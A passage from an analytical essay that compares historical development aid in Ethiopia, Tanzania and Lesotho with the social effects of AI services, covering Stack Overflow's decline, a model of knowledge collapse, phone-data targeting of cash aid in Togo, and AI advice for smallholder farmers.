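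The number of advanced questions may have fallen even though their share grew. It would have fallen if the total number of questions dropped by more than about 72 percent over the period.

In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) studied who was leaving. They took everyone who had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT's release, separated those who mostly asked questions from those who mostly answered them, and compared each group's activity in the following year with its earlier trend. People who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and wrote more answers. Their answers increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, and question askers were less likely to accept them. People who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers, but question askers accepted a larger share of them.

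This study had no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of what Kim and colleagues found. A beginner who asked dozens of questions in 2022 might well have asked fewer and answered more in 2023 even without ChatGPT. The fall in answers from experienced members is probably the more important finding for the public, because later readers come for those answers.

The public loses very little when one more question about loops goes unasked, since Stack Overflow already explains loops many times over. People still bring new subjects to the site. The share of questions about OpenAI's programming tools grew almost nineteenfold after ChatGPT's release, though from a tiny base. So far, the site has mostly lost the questions that added least to what it already contained. The loss could still become a serious problem if people also stop writing about things nobody has explained before.

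### How good advice could run down shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, show how a decline in shared knowledge could reinforce itself. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of a particular situation, such as one patient's symptoms. Effort produces both. A programmer who works out why her software crashes can repair it, and she also learns something that would help others. But each person adds so little to general knowledge that nobody works harder for its sake. People make an effort to understand their own situation, and AI can increasingly provide that understanding for them.

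Three equations, given here in simplified notation, describe what follows. How accurately a person understands her own situation, S, is the sum of what she knows already, what her effort e teaches her, and the accuracy of the AI's advice, A:

S = S₀ + a·e + A

Her effort depends on the reward for it:

e = [c · P(K) · p(S)]^ε

P(K) is her chance of getting the general part of the decision right, which rises with the stock of general knowledge, K. p(S) is how much slightly more knowledge of her own situation would improve her chances, and it gets smaller as S increases. More general knowledge therefore encourages effort, and better AI advice discourages it. The exponent ε measures how strongly people respond to the reward, and a, b, c and d are fixed numbers.

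Everyone's effort adds to the stock of general knowledge, but the world keeps changing, so some of that knowledge goes out of date:

1/K(next year) = 1/(K + b·e) + d

Suppose the stock is 10, effort adds 2.5 a year, and d is 0.02. Each year the stock rises to 12.5, then falls back to 10 as the world changes. If AI advice halves people's effort, the stock drops to 9.2 after a year and would settle at 7.3. However, people with less general knowledge also gain less from studying their own situation, so they reduce their effort again and the stock falls further.

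Whether the stock stops falling depends on ε. If the reward for effort drops by 10 percent, people reduce their effort by 10 percent when ε is 1 and by 34 percent when ε is 4. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that 4 is the critical value. When the stock, K, is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to K², while the effort people choose is proportional to K^(ε/2). If ε is greater than 4, the effort people make shrinks faster than the effort required as K falls.

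Below that value, better AI advice reduces a community's general knowledge, but only to a new stable level. Above it, a community that starts with too little general knowledge will lose what it has. And if the AI is accurate enough, every community will lose its general knowledge, however much it had at the start. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. The AI's advice is as accurate as before, but it no longer helps anyone because, in their model, understanding one's own situation is useless without general knowledge.

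More accurate AI advice can make people worse off well before general knowledge collapses. The first improvements in accuracy may help people more than the loss of general knowledge hurts them. As the advice gets better, each further improvement helps their decisions less, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator could deliberately make AI advice less precise, after suspending it entirely if general knowledge needs time to recover. They also find that better ways of sharing what people learn always help, because each person's effort then benefits more people.

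### Objections to the model

Nobody knows whether ε is above 4 in any real occupation. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate it, and the Stack Overflow studies can't be used to estimate it because they measure public posting, not the effort people put into understanding a problem.

The model also treats people as identical, whereas Kallel and El Louadi expect ε to vary widely between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, and can be liable for their mistakes, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because a machine gives good answers. Many people also learn out of curiosity or pride in their work, which the model leaves out. Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this, saying that requirements such as minimum years of medical training make effort less sensitive to its reward. A collapse is more plausible in fields where people learn only to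 get a task done and nobody checks what they understand.

Programmers who stopped posting on Stack Overflow may be working through the same problems in private chats or on their companies' internal websites. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the central difficulty in interpreting the decline in posting. Knowledge shared this way still exists, but outsiders cannot read it. An AI company that learns from its users' conversations could pass on some of what they discovered, though it would then control who gets it and at what price.

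Another objection is that AI can itself add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, whose results biologists everywhere can use. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extended version of their model, where AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each year. This prevents the stock of general knowledge from falling to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. Kallel and El Louadi reply that AI's contribution may grow as its advice improves, so the total could rise. This seems to be the most serious objection, because the advances that make AI a better adviser often make it a better researcher too. AI can also help people share what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a report that others can read.

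The assumption that advice is useless without general knowledge also looks too strong for many everyday decisions. Someone who knows nothing about medicine can still benefit from being told to go to hospital. The assumption is more reasonable for a professional who has to judge whether the advice makes sense.

Kallel and El Louadi doubt that anyone could carry out the proposal to make AI less precise. A company that weakened its own product would lose customers to its competitors, and governments would struggle to agree on a common limit or to check that others kept to it. Deliberately worse medical advice would also harm patients now, for a benefit that nobody has yet measured.

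### How the conditions compare with food aid

Free AI help, like free grain, discourages local producers only if it replaces something they would have supplied. Free ChatGPT doesn't reduce Sarvam's sales if the people using it would never have paid for an Indian assistant, and it doesn't reduce posts on Stack Overflow if they would never have posted there.

Dependence also requires a free supply that people can rely on, and most Ethiopian households could not rely on food aid. An AI assistant is available every day, which makes it safer for people to stop learning something, at least until the free period ends. In this respect, the worry about dependence may be more justified for AI than for food aid.

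Both arguments involve a threshold. The one suggested for Ethiopia was an amount of aid, about a tenth of the harvest. The one in the knowledge model depends on how accurate the advice is, and it exists only if people respond very strongly to the reward for effort.

Food aid and the knowledge model differ most in what happens as local supply shrinks. Once food aid stops, higher prices encourage farmers to plant again. Indian AI developers might also benefit if foreign companies raised their prices, although a company that has lost its engineers may take longer to recover than a farmer with an empty field. In the knowledge model, however, the less a community knows, the less its members gain from trying to learn, so the decline may continue even if AI stops improving.

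That makes the possible harm worse than with grain, but there is much less evidence for it. Researchers studying AI and shared knowledge have barely begun to make the kind of adjustments that changed economists' view of food aid in Ethiopia, and most of their work concerns a single website for programmers.

A helper can also support the producers whose work it might replace, as Operation Flood did when it used donated milk to build up India's dairy cooperatives. OpenAI has partnered with Stack Overflow since 2024 to bring the site's content into its models. But the agreement is with the company that runs the site, and the volunteers who write the answers still need a reason to keep writing them.

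## Tanzania's planned villages and the limits of planning from above

Between 1973 and 1976, the government of Tanzania ordered the rural population to live in villages. Unlike free grain or a free chatbot, this help was compulsory. Many people had been living in scattered homesteads near their fields, and President Julius Nyerere wanted them close enough together to share schools, clinics and clean water. The resettlement became a leading example in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott's book about why governments' grand plans to improve people's lives so often fail.

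### From an invitation to an order

Nyerere called his policy ujamaa, Swahili for "familyhood". He imagined villages whose members would farm together and share the results, as he believed African extended families had always done. At first he insisted that they join freely. In 1968, after some local politicians had used threats to start villages, he wrote that nobody could be forced into one, and that if only seven people out of twenty wanted to begin, the village should begin with those seven. *Peasants and Bureaucrats* (Coulson, 1975) traces how, within six years, the government came to force people into villages.

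Some Tanzanians had already started villages on their own, about 1,000 of them in 1962 and 1963, but farming proved harder than many settlers had expected. The government abandoned these villages in favour of a few dozen supervised schemes, which an unpublished official report judged a disastrous waste of money. The most admired independent effort was the Ruvuma Development Association, a group of 16 self-governing villages that FIRST (2021) describes as the laboratory for Nyerere's ideas. The ruling party banned it in 1969, supposedly for encouraging opposition, though Coulson suspects the real reason was that it managed without the party.

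Officials then promised services to any group that would call itself an ujamaa village, so unproductive villages often received as much help as productive ones. In 1970 President Nyerere sent out planning teams, which spent a few days at most in each village and wrote long lists of things for the government to provide. Regional officials began moving whole populations in campaigns they called operations. On 6 November 1973, Nyerere announced that living in villages was an order, which officials were to carry out by the end of 1976. By then the government was losing interest in collective farming, and according to *Agrarian Crisis and Economic Liberalisation in Tanzania*, systematic attempts at it ended during 1975.

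Mapolu, in *Tanzania*, gives the official figures for the mainland.

| Year | People in registered villages | Share of population | Villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 531,000 | under 5% | 1,956 |
| 1973 | 2.0 million | 14% | 5,628 |
| 1975 | 9.2 million | about 60% | 6,384 |
| 1977 | over 13 million | about 79% | 7,300 |

These figures count people living in villages, not people who moved. In a 1977 statement that Shivji quotes in *The village in Mwalimu Nyerere's thought*, Nyerere said that about 70 percent of Tanzanians had moved home in three years. Unless he meant only rural people, that would be too high even if everyone in a registered village in 1975 had just arrived. Many villagers had not moved. Lal (2012) found in *Self-Reliance and the State* that officials in the south-eastern region of Mtwara sometimes just recorded existing settlements as ujamaa villages. In the Rufiji delta,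 officials created villages by drawing boundaries around people who stayed where they were, according to Briggs (1979) in *Villagisation and the 1974–6 Economic Crisis in Tanzania*. Scott estimates that the government forcibly moved at least five million people. That seems more plausible than nine or thirteen million, but nobody kept a reliable count.

### What people lost and gained

Officials placed many villages along main roads, whatever the soil was like. People in Karagwe had to leave the fertile valleys they farmed for roads along the hilltops, while people in nearby Kibondo had to leave fertile hills for a road along the valley. In Mwanza, Coulson reports, builders put houses on the best cotton land.

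*State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that most families moved less than 8 kilometres. Even that could be too far for a farmer on foot to guard a crop against animals. Scott adds that crowding people and livestock together encouraged cholera and cattle disease.

Some people also lost their homes. Lesira Samburi, a Maasai leader interviewed in African Arguments' *Tanzania*, said that officials burned his community's homesteads and that nobody knew why. Tundu Lissu, later an opposition candidate for president, was six when the government planned to move his village, Mahambe, to barren land in a forest. His father and other elders travelled to the capital and got the decision reversed. Officials then declared Mahambe too small, so the villagers arranged for the government to demolish smaller settlements nearby and send their residents to Mahambe.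 That brought it up to the required 250 households, but the houses were too scattered and the wrong size, so officials knocked them down. The villagers rebuilt them in a straight line without help.

Other memories are more favourable. Samburi said most of his community came to see that living together brought better services. Lal interviewed elderly people in three Mtwara villages in 2008, and several women said they felt safer with neighbours who would come if there was a thief. Many also remembered promises of help that brought little. One man said the government had sent only fertiliser, which nobody there knew how to use.

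### Harvests, drought and prices

Food ran short while people were moving. Tanzania imported more than 25,000 tons of maize in 1973, then spent 1.2 billion shillings on food imports between March 1974 and September 1975. The national order came too late in 1973 to have caused that year's imports. Coulson attributes them partly to drought and partly to lost production in places such as Ismani, a maize-growing area where an operation had already taken place.

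Mapolu, citing Coulson, argues that rainfall over the decade was not low enough to explain the shortages. But a ten-year average can look normal even if one year had a severe drought. Mapolu puts more weight on how the state treated farmers. It paid cotton growers only about 40 percent of what it received for their crop, and maize growers about a third of the shop price. Farmers responded by growing less for sale or selling on the black market. The state's maize purchases fell from 223,000 tons in 1978–79 to 105,000 in 1980–81, but these figures leave out the maize farmers ate or sold illegally, so they don't measure how much farmers grew. Mapolu also reports that food production grew by 5 percent a year between 1972 and 1980, which is hard to reconcile with his view that it stagnated or fell.

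The best evidence that resettlement itself reduced harvests is local. Officials moved people off good land, and as planting fell in 1974, most districts brought back colonial rules that set a minimum area for each farmer to cultivate. In Dodoma, officials planned to bar farmers from buses and trains unless they carried a card showing they had planted six acres for each wife. Villagization probably made the shortages worse, but nobody has worked out how much of the national shortfall it caused. Carlitz and colleagues cite a 2012 thesis by their co-author Philip Osafo-Kwaako, which found that places with more villagization later had better schooling and public services but lower household consumption.

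### Foreign advice and money

Tanzania's government ordered the resettlement, but foreign donors influenced that government. The World Bank had recommended the supervised settlements of the early 1960s. In 1972, on the advice of the American consultancy McKinsey, Tanzania abolished its elected local councils and sent central government staff to the regions, where organising the resettlement became one of their main tasks. Farmers therefore lost their local representatives shortly before officials came to move them.

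Tanzania took aid from many countries, including $45.5 million from China in 1964. Ludovick Mwijage, whom Nyerere's government later imprisoned without trial, recalled handing out American food in ujamaa villages and believed Tanzania would have collapsed without foreign aid. If he was right, the donors protected villagers from hunger and the government from some of the consequences of its mistaken policy.

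Donors could be as dismissive of villagers as officials were. Both discouraged villagers from working on their own water supplies because hired labourers were quicker and more predictable, so the villagers didn't fully understand how to repair what the labourers had built. Coulson describes this in the first half of his article, published by Awaaz Magazine as *The Evolution of Rural Policies in Tanzania*.

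### Scott's explanation

Scott argued that a state's plan turns into a disaster when four conditions occur together (summarized in Bähre and Lecocq, *The Drama of Development*, 2007). The first is legibility: the state sorts people and land into simple categories that officials can read and act on. A family in a registered village beside a road is easier to teach, vaccinate and tax than one that moves its fields every few years. The second is high modernism, the belief that experts can redesign society scientifically. Scott considers this an ideology because its followers rely on the prestige of science without routinely testing their ideas, and often settle for what looks modern. The third is an authoritarian state that is willing and able to impose the plan by force, and the fourth is a civil society too weak to resist it.

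Such plans do badly because they leave out local knowledge, or metis. Coulson's examples fit this explanation. Farmers on Ukara, an island in Lake Victoria, developed a system of manuring, terraces and irrigation before colonial rule and without official advice. It supported 537 people per square mile on ordinary soil. Elsewhere, government advisers told farmers to plant cotton early, when it made sense for families to plant the maize they would eat. They also recommended fertiliser in dry Dodoma. In a bad year the crop there failed even with fertiliser, so farmers who had followed the advice were in debt just when they needed money for food.

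### Is it a theory of failure or a list of failures?

Bradford DeLong, an economist who describes himself as a liberal Keynesian, admired the book but found much of it familiar. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999) points out that Friedrich Hayek had argued decades earlier that central planners can never gather the knowledge scattered among the people on the spot, and that markets use this knowledge better. Scott claimed that standardisation by markets could do as much damage as standardisation by states, but DeLong calls this claim "at best undemonstrated". He argues that people buy tasteless, machine-picked tomatoes because they are cheap, and that companies that ignore their workers' skills lose out to competitors that use them.

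DeLong also asks why Scott opened with German foresters who ruined their forests rather than the English farmers who learned through systematic experiment how to rotate crops and keep soil fertile. Scott's choice of cases is a serious problem for the theory, because a collection of disasters can show what they had in common but not how often the same conditions led to something harmless or useful. Finding that out would require selecting large state plans before knowing how they turned out, then comparing those that met all four conditions with those that did not.

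Bähre and Lecocq raise a related objection, that Scott's theory is very hard to disprove. If a planned city or farm works, Scott can say that its residents quietly adapted the plan and deserve the credit, which may well be true in particular cases. They also doubt that African states could read their populations well, since many lacked a complete census or a working tax system. Tanzania's government seems to have planned the moves without knowing much about the people it was moving, and to have moved them partly to make them legible to the state.

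The historian Leander Schneider, whose research on Tanzania Bähre and Lecocq summarise, puts less weight on the tidy plans and more on the authoritarian way officials carried them out. The history of ujamaa supports him. When voluntary villages failed, their members could leave, and many of the villages disappeared. Once officials could compel people to move, they repeated the same mistakes across most of the country within about a year. Lal objects that Scott's explanation leaves out what ujamaa meant to the people who took part, some of whom were enthusiastic. Scott's conditions seem more useful for explaining how a bad plan does so much damage than for predicting which plans will be bad.

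### What villagization did to the next generation

Nyerere also wanted to make one nation out of more than 120 ethnic groups, and Carlitz and colleagues tested whether he succeeded. Children in the new villages had to take political education, which taught loyalty to the nation over the tribe. Only people of primary-school age during the policy had these lessons, and the share of a district's rural population living in registered villages ranged from 52 to 100 percent.

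Carlitz and colleagues measured the gap in attitudes between people who were of school age at the time and people slightly too old or too young, then checked whether it was wider in districts with more villagization. Because this method compares gaps, neither a district that had always been more patriotic nor a generation that was more patriotic everywhere would distort the result.

About two decades after the policy ended, the gap was indeed wider. An increase in villagization of one standard deviation, or about 8 percentage points, made the school-age group identify with Tanzania over their ethnic group by an extra 0.23 standard deviations. Men in that group were also 6.1 percentage points more likely to marry a woman from another ethnic group. Villagization had little effect on the identity of people who had not been at school during the policy, so Carlitz and colleagues think the effect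 came from the combination of new villages and new lessons.

The same people were more willing to respect the state's authority, more approving of one-party rule and more trusting of state media. They demanded less democratic accountability, and they did not trust other ethnic groups any more than before.

This result calls for some caution. The surveys recorded where people lived as adults, not where they grew up, although Carlitz and colleagues calculate that migration is unlikely to explain much of the result. In most districts nearly everyone lived in a registered village, so the estimate depends on the few districts where many people did not. Osafo-Kwaako's thesis found opposite effects on ethnic identity and support for one-party rule, but it compared different age groups and left out those who experienced both the villages and the lessons.

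If these findings are right, ujamaa is harder to judge. The policy achieved one of its main aims, and Tanzania has avoided much of the ethnic conflict that troubled other new states. But the policy also taught recipients to approve of the helper, so their later approval is weak evidence that the help was good for them.

### Machines that classify people

The officials Scott describes used maps, censuses and registers. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) argues that software now does much of the same work. It calls this high-tech modernism, and defines it as the use of machine learning to organise social, economic and political life. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a person wrote.

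A government office might sort citizens into a dozen broad groups, while Netflix sorts its viewers into more than 2,000 and keeps adjusting them. Netflix's groups discard less information than a census form does, and they change when people behave in unexpected ways, which is a flexibility that would have helped Tanzania's planners.

Farrell and Fourcade worry about what people can do when the categories are wrong. American banks once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them Black. This was unjust, but anyone could see it on a map and organise against it. A modern lender might score each applicant on hundreds of signals, including how charged they usually keep their phone. The applicant doesn't know which signals counted and has no obvious group of fellow victims to join. The software adjusts to what people do next, but only to serve whatever goal the company has chosen. Farrell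 and Fourcade support their argument with examples, but they do not measure how often such systems treat people worse than the officials they replaced.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to the poorest people in rural areas but had no register identifying them. Researchers first used satellite images and other data to find the 100 poorest districts. They then surveyed several thousand phone users about their living standards and trained a machine-learning model to estimate poverty from phone use, such as calls and mobile payments. The model was applied to other subscribers in those districts, and the government and the charity GiveDirectly paid those it placed below a cut-off of $1.25 a day.

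Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, compared this method with the alternatives. The method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered, but 9 to 35 percent more than methods that rely on a full register of households, which Togo did not have time to compile. Even with the phone data, the programme's rules would have missed about half of the poorest people in the rural survey. Others did not get the money because they had no phone, lacked the voter card they needed to register, or never tried to register.

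So the model improved on what Togo could otherwise have done in an emergency, but it was a poor substitute for knowing who lived where. Another option, tested in Indonesia, is to ask neighbours who is poor.

In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), Aiken and colleagues later compared people in Togo who had received the cash with others whom a lottery had left out. Recipients reported better food security and mental health in surveys, but the researchers could not detect an improvement from phone records alone. Phone data had been good enough to help choose recipients, but a government relying on it to judge the programme might have concluded that the money did nothing.

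### One AI or several

An AI system can also centralise knowledge without classifying anyone, if people everywhere begin taking their answers from the same source. Two of the economists behind the model of knowledge collapse have studied this with other colleagues. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, start with people who each know something and repeatedly revise their beliefs by averaging those of the people they listen to. They then add an AI that learns from everyone's beliefs and gives its own answer back:

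AI's new answer = ρ × its last answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

Person's new belief = (1 − β) × average of the people they listen to + β × AI's answer

A high ρ means the AI updates slowly, and a high β means the person relies on it heavily. The weights in the AI's average represent how much each group contributes to its training data. Over time, everyone settles on the same belief, which may be some way from the truth.

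Now suppose there are two communities and two topics, and each community has first-hand knowledge of only one of the topics. The true answer on both topics is 1. Informed people start at 1 on average, and uninformed people start at 0. One community is twice as large as the other, and people are three times as likely to link within their own community as outside it. Let ρ be 0.5.

If everyone relies on a single AI for half of each new belief, and the AI gives the larger community 70 percent of the weight, beliefs settle at 0.71 on the larger community's topic and 0.29 on the smaller community's topic. The two results always add up to 1 because the AI uses the same weights for both topics, so giving the smaller community more weight would improve the answer on its topic and worsen the other by the same amount.

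Two local AIs do better, because each can learn about one topic from the community that knows it. If people rely on their own community's AI for half of each new belief on its topic, and on the other community's AI for 30 percent, their beliefs settle at 0.90 and 0.70. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that replacing local AIs with a single global one always worsens learning on at least one topic. They also find that if a global AI updates too quickly, essentially no choice of weights reliably improves learning, because the AI keeps learning from beliefs it has already influenced.

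The result depends on the model's assumption that a global AI must trust each community equally on every topic. A real assistant could learn to rely on fishermen about fish and farmers about soil, or look up local documents before answering, and would then behave more like a collection of local AIs. The model also makes pooling look worse by assuming that uninformed people start with a definite wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. The theorem suggests that an assistant can be unreliable about places where people write little, even if it learns from everyone, but these assumptions keep it from being a general argument against large AI companies.

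### How far AI services meet Scott's conditions

Legibility is the condition that AI services meet most fully. Phone records and conversations can reveal a lot about people without anyone moving them to roadside villages. Conversations also preserve details that a form would leave out, such as why a farmer plants maize before cotton, but these details help only if someone designs the service to use them.

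Whether a project is high modernist depends on how the helper behaves. Unlike Scott's planners, the researchers in Togo published how many people their method missed. A ministry that trusted a model over every farmer who disagreed with the model would be much closer to Scott's description.

A company that sells an assistant cannot force anyone to follow its advice, so an ordinary chatbot does not meet Scott's condition of coercion. DeLong would expect dissatisfied customers to correct it. If Scott was right about markets, though, a popular assistant could still displace local knowledge because each person finds it convenient. Governments can go further and make access to something people need depend on an AI system. Nobody forced Togolese villagers to take part, but those who wanted the cash had to accept the model's estimate of how poor they were.

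People's ability to resist varies most. Subscribers can cancel, and in many countries people can go to a court or a newspaper. But they also need to know what to resist. The elders of Mahambe knew what the government had decided and where to complain, and for a while they won. If a model scores a villager as slightly too rich for help, she may not know that a model was involved, and her neighbours may have received the money.

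## Lesotho's Thaba-Tseka project and AI advice for farmers

Between 1975 and 1984, the World Bank and the governments of Canada, Britain and Lesotho paid for a project to develop farming around Thaba-Tseka, in the mountains of Lesotho, a small country surrounded by South Africa. Unlike in Tanzania, nobody forced people to move into villages. The project failed mainly because its planners misunderstood how people in the area made a living. James Ferguson, an anthropologist who arrived while it was under way, wrote about it in *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990). Developers of AI services that advise small farmers could repeat the mistake if they assume that farmers mainly lack knowledge.

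### A country of farmers, on paper

World Bank economists reporting on Lesotho in 1975 noticed that rural families grew crops but earned little from them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), an anonymous reader's account of Ferguson's book. They also noticed that more than 60 percent of the area's young men worked in South African mines, and that many families kept large herds of thin cattle and rarely sold any, even when they were short of money.

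The economists fitted these facts into a familiar story. They described Lesotho as a country of subsistence farmers and thought that failing soil had recently driven the young men abroad. They assumed that families kept their cattle because the animals were too low in quality to sell or the market was too hard to reach. The project therefore began with a regional centre, a road, better seed and a network of farm advisers, according to Ludewig's *Reading Notes* on the book. It concentrated on livestock because about 90 percent of the land was suitable only for grazing.

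Most households lived on wages. Nearly 130,000 men from Lesotho worked in South African mines in 1977, out of a population of about 1.25 million. Murray reports in *From Granary to Labour Reserve* that about 70 percent of the average rural household's income came from migrants' earnings and only 6 percent from crops. *Socio-Economic Structure and Traditional Authorities in Lesotho* gives similar figures for the Thaba Bosiu area: 59 percent from migrant labour and 6 percent from crops. If the project had doubled every harvest, it would have raised the average rural household's income by about 6 percent.

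The Basotho, as the people of Lesotho are known, were not new to markets either. In 1873 they exported 100,000 bags of grain, much of it to feed South Africa's diamond miners. Murray traces how they lost this trade. They had already lost much of their farmland under a treaty after a war. Cheap American and Australian grain then arrived by rail, and a neighbouring Boer republic tried to tax grain from Lesotho to protect its white farmers. The population grew and the soil wore out. In 1933, after a severe drought, the country had to import more than 350,000 bags of maize. Men had been leaving to work in South Africa for about a century by the time the World Bank described the practice as a recent response to bad harvests.

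### Why owners kept their cattle

The project held monthly cattle auctions and planned a small feedlot and a slaughterhouse. Its staff reasoned that if owners had somewhere to sell surplus animals, they would keep fewer and the overgrazed pastures would recover. But the people Ferguson interviewed already knew where the market was, how to get there and the price of cattle on almost any day.

*Cattle Marketing Policy in Lesotho* (Swallow and Brokken, 1987) showed that cattle owners had good financial reasons not to sell. An owner compares what an animal will fetch today with everything it will produce if he keeps it, including milk, dung, calves and ploughing. If he sold an animal for 340 maloti, the average price at rural auctions in 1985, and banked the money, he would have the equivalent of 306 maloti a year later, because savings accounts lost about 10 percent of their value each year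 after inflation. Keeping the animal would have given him about 372, based on the paper's estimate that cattle returned 9.4 percent a year. Owners who did want to sell could often get more by selling locally than at auction. Male cattle sold locally brought an average of 443 maloti, partly because the buyers wanted live animals that could plough.

Ferguson put more weight on social rules, which he called the "bovine mystique". Families used cattle to pay bridewealth, the gift that a husband's family gives to his wife's, and a miner built up a herd to support himself once he was too old or injured to work. Astral Codex Ten compares the herds to American retirement accounts, which people also leave alone when they could use the cash. The two explanations are compatible. Most people who sold cattle at auctions in 1985 and 1986 did so because they urgently needed money, as one would expect whether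 the animals were an investment, a pension or both.

If Swallow and Brokken were right, the project could even have made overgrazing worse. When owners expect higher prices to last, cattle become a better investment, so it makes sense to build up the herd. Better savings accounts might have reduced the number of cattle more than better auctions would have.

The Basotho's trade in sheep and goats is another, simpler reason to doubt that they needed lessons in commerce. In the mid-1980s they owned about 2.4 million sheep and goats and only 522,000 cattle. The anthropologist Colin Hoag argues in *The Fluvial Imagination* that anthropologists and conservation officials have focused on unsold cattle, which has obscured how skilfully people traded the smaller animals.

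The project's staff wanted livestock owners to switch to improved breeds. The owners replied that such animals would die in the mountains and would need expensive fodder, and that growing the fodder would take land they needed for food. The staff learned little from these objections. Officials almost always recorded them as a lack of understanding, according to a passage from the book in Thought Provokers' *Practicing "Development" (Ferguson, 1990)*.

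In 1979 the project fenced 1,500 hectares for a grazing association open only to owners of high-quality animals. A Canadian evaluation called the association "an outstanding achievement". But the project had no legal power to restrict grazing, and by the end of the next year people had cut or knocked down much of the fence, stolen the gates and burned the manager's office.

### Do agencies see only what they can treat?

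Ferguson thought these mistakes were too consistent to be accidents. In an extract in Thought Provokers' *Constructing "Development" (Ferguson, 1990)*, he writes that the statistics in such reports are "always wrong in the same way". He argued that an agency describes a country's problems in a form that its own programmes can treat. The World Bank could pay for roads and seed, but it could not change what villagers complained about, which was South Africa's immigration laws and the way the mines treated their workers. An analyst who dwelt on those subjects, or on Lesotho's unelected government, would have produced a report the Bank had no use for. In *Humanity interview with James Ferguson, pt. 1*, he told Gilman and Ticktin that the reports' writers were good at their job, which was to produce "usable objects" rather than good anthropology.

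*Parkinson's Law and the Ideology of Statistics* rejects the more charitable explanation that the economists made an honest mistake with limited data. It argues that an honest, well-intentioned reader of the same information would not naturally have reached the Bank's recommendations. Ignorance is an unlikely excuse, since the Bank noted in its own 1975 report that migrants earned more than Lesotho's entire gross domestic product. But this doesn't show whether the economists were serving the agency's needs or just following the habits of their profession.

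It is also reasonable for a helper to work on what it can change. The Bank was not going to reform South African mining, and a farm project that helped a little might still have been worth paying for. But by 1978 an appraisal had concluded that the project's technical measures were of "little significance" without far-reaching changes that it had no power to make, and the project continued for another six years.

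Swallow and Brokken's research is evidence against the strongest version of Ferguson's argument. American and Canadian public agencies supported it, and Brokken had worked in Lesotho's agriculture ministry, yet the two rejected the official account of cattle owners. Agencies can evidently pay for a better account, although this one came three years after the project had ended.

### What the project did for the government

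Ferguson's other main argument was that a project can fail at its stated aims and still extend the power of the state. Lesotho's prime minister, Leabua Jonathan, had lost the 1970 election and refused to leave office. Thaba-Tseka was an opposition stronghold. The project's money helped build a new district capital, which also served as a military base, and roads that made the area easier to tax and police. Village committees that were in effect branches of the ruling party chose the workers for hundreds of project jobs, and villagers often alleged that the party's supporters got them first. When Ferguson raised this connection in 1983, the project's coordinator said he had never heard of it and that the project couldn't risk getting involved in politics.

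The government also took some of the best fields, without compensation, for firewood plantations and pony breeding. People uprooted the saplings, and someone drove the ponies off a cliff. Project officials wondered why anyone would oppose trees and horses. Ferguson's title refers to the practice of presenting political decisions, such as whose land to take, as technical ones.

He did not think Lesotho's government had gained the kind of control that Scott's planners wanted. He told Gilman and Ticktin that it controlled very little but had acquired more offices, more staff and more procedures that people had to go through.

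It is hard to know how much of this the project caused. Jonathan's government had strong reasons to put soldiers and a road in an opposition area, and might have found the money elsewhere. Villagers also had some power, and got the government to lift the grazing restrictions. Ferguson's argument may also apply only to a particular period. *Development, politics, and the centralization of state power in Lesotho, 1960-75* (Aerni-Flessner, 2014) describes how Lesotho's politicians in the 1960s used development to debate who should take part in politics. Aid worked as Ferguson described only from the mid-1970s, when there was much more of it.

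Some aid does not seem to strengthen whoever is in power. Astral Codex Ten cites research on GiveDirectly's cash transfers to Kenyan households, which found that people took more part in community life but did not vote differently. GiveDirectly pays people directly, so no party committee decides who benefits.

### From a spoken question to an answer

Farmers in poor countries often lack advice. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) reports that India has about one public farm adviser for every 1,150 farmers and Kenya has one for every 5,000. India's government advisers reach only 10 percent of farm households, and farmers with large holdings are far more likely to see one than farmers with small plots. Many farmers instead ask the local seed and chemical dealer, who earns more by recommending more.

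A farmer can hold down a button on her phone at any hour and ask an AI service in Marathi why her cotton leaves are turning yellow. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text, which the service translates if necessary. The service then searches trusted documents for relevant passages and may add the weather forecast or market prices for her district. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, uses this material to write a short reply in her language. If she sends a photograph, another model compares the leaf with pictures of known pests and diseases. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes roughly this sequence for MahaVISTAAR-AI, a chatbot in the state of Maharashtra that also shows farmers the source of each answer.

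An early mistake can make the advice useless, as when the software mishears the name of a pest and searches for the wrong insect. Farmers also leave out details. Wang Yaojun of China Agricultural University, whose team built an app for Kenya, told Qian (2026) that a service has to infer what a farmer means from her profile, her location and the time of year. His comments appear in *让非洲小农户用上中国大模型，现实吗？*, a report on whether Chinese models are a realistic option for African smallholders. Such guesses are necessary, but they can introduce the designer's assumptions. For example, a service that can search only farming manuals will tend to treat every question as one about farming.

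Even a correct answer may not help a farmer who can't act on it. Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer who photographs her damaged maize and asks about it in Kikuyu. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that devastates crops across Africa, and recommends a chemical spray that she can't afford. The service has succeeded by the measures an engineer would check first, such as whether the app understood her and identified the pest. But her harvest will be no better unless someone offers her a cheaper treatment or the money for this one.

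### Services in India, Kenya and Lesotho

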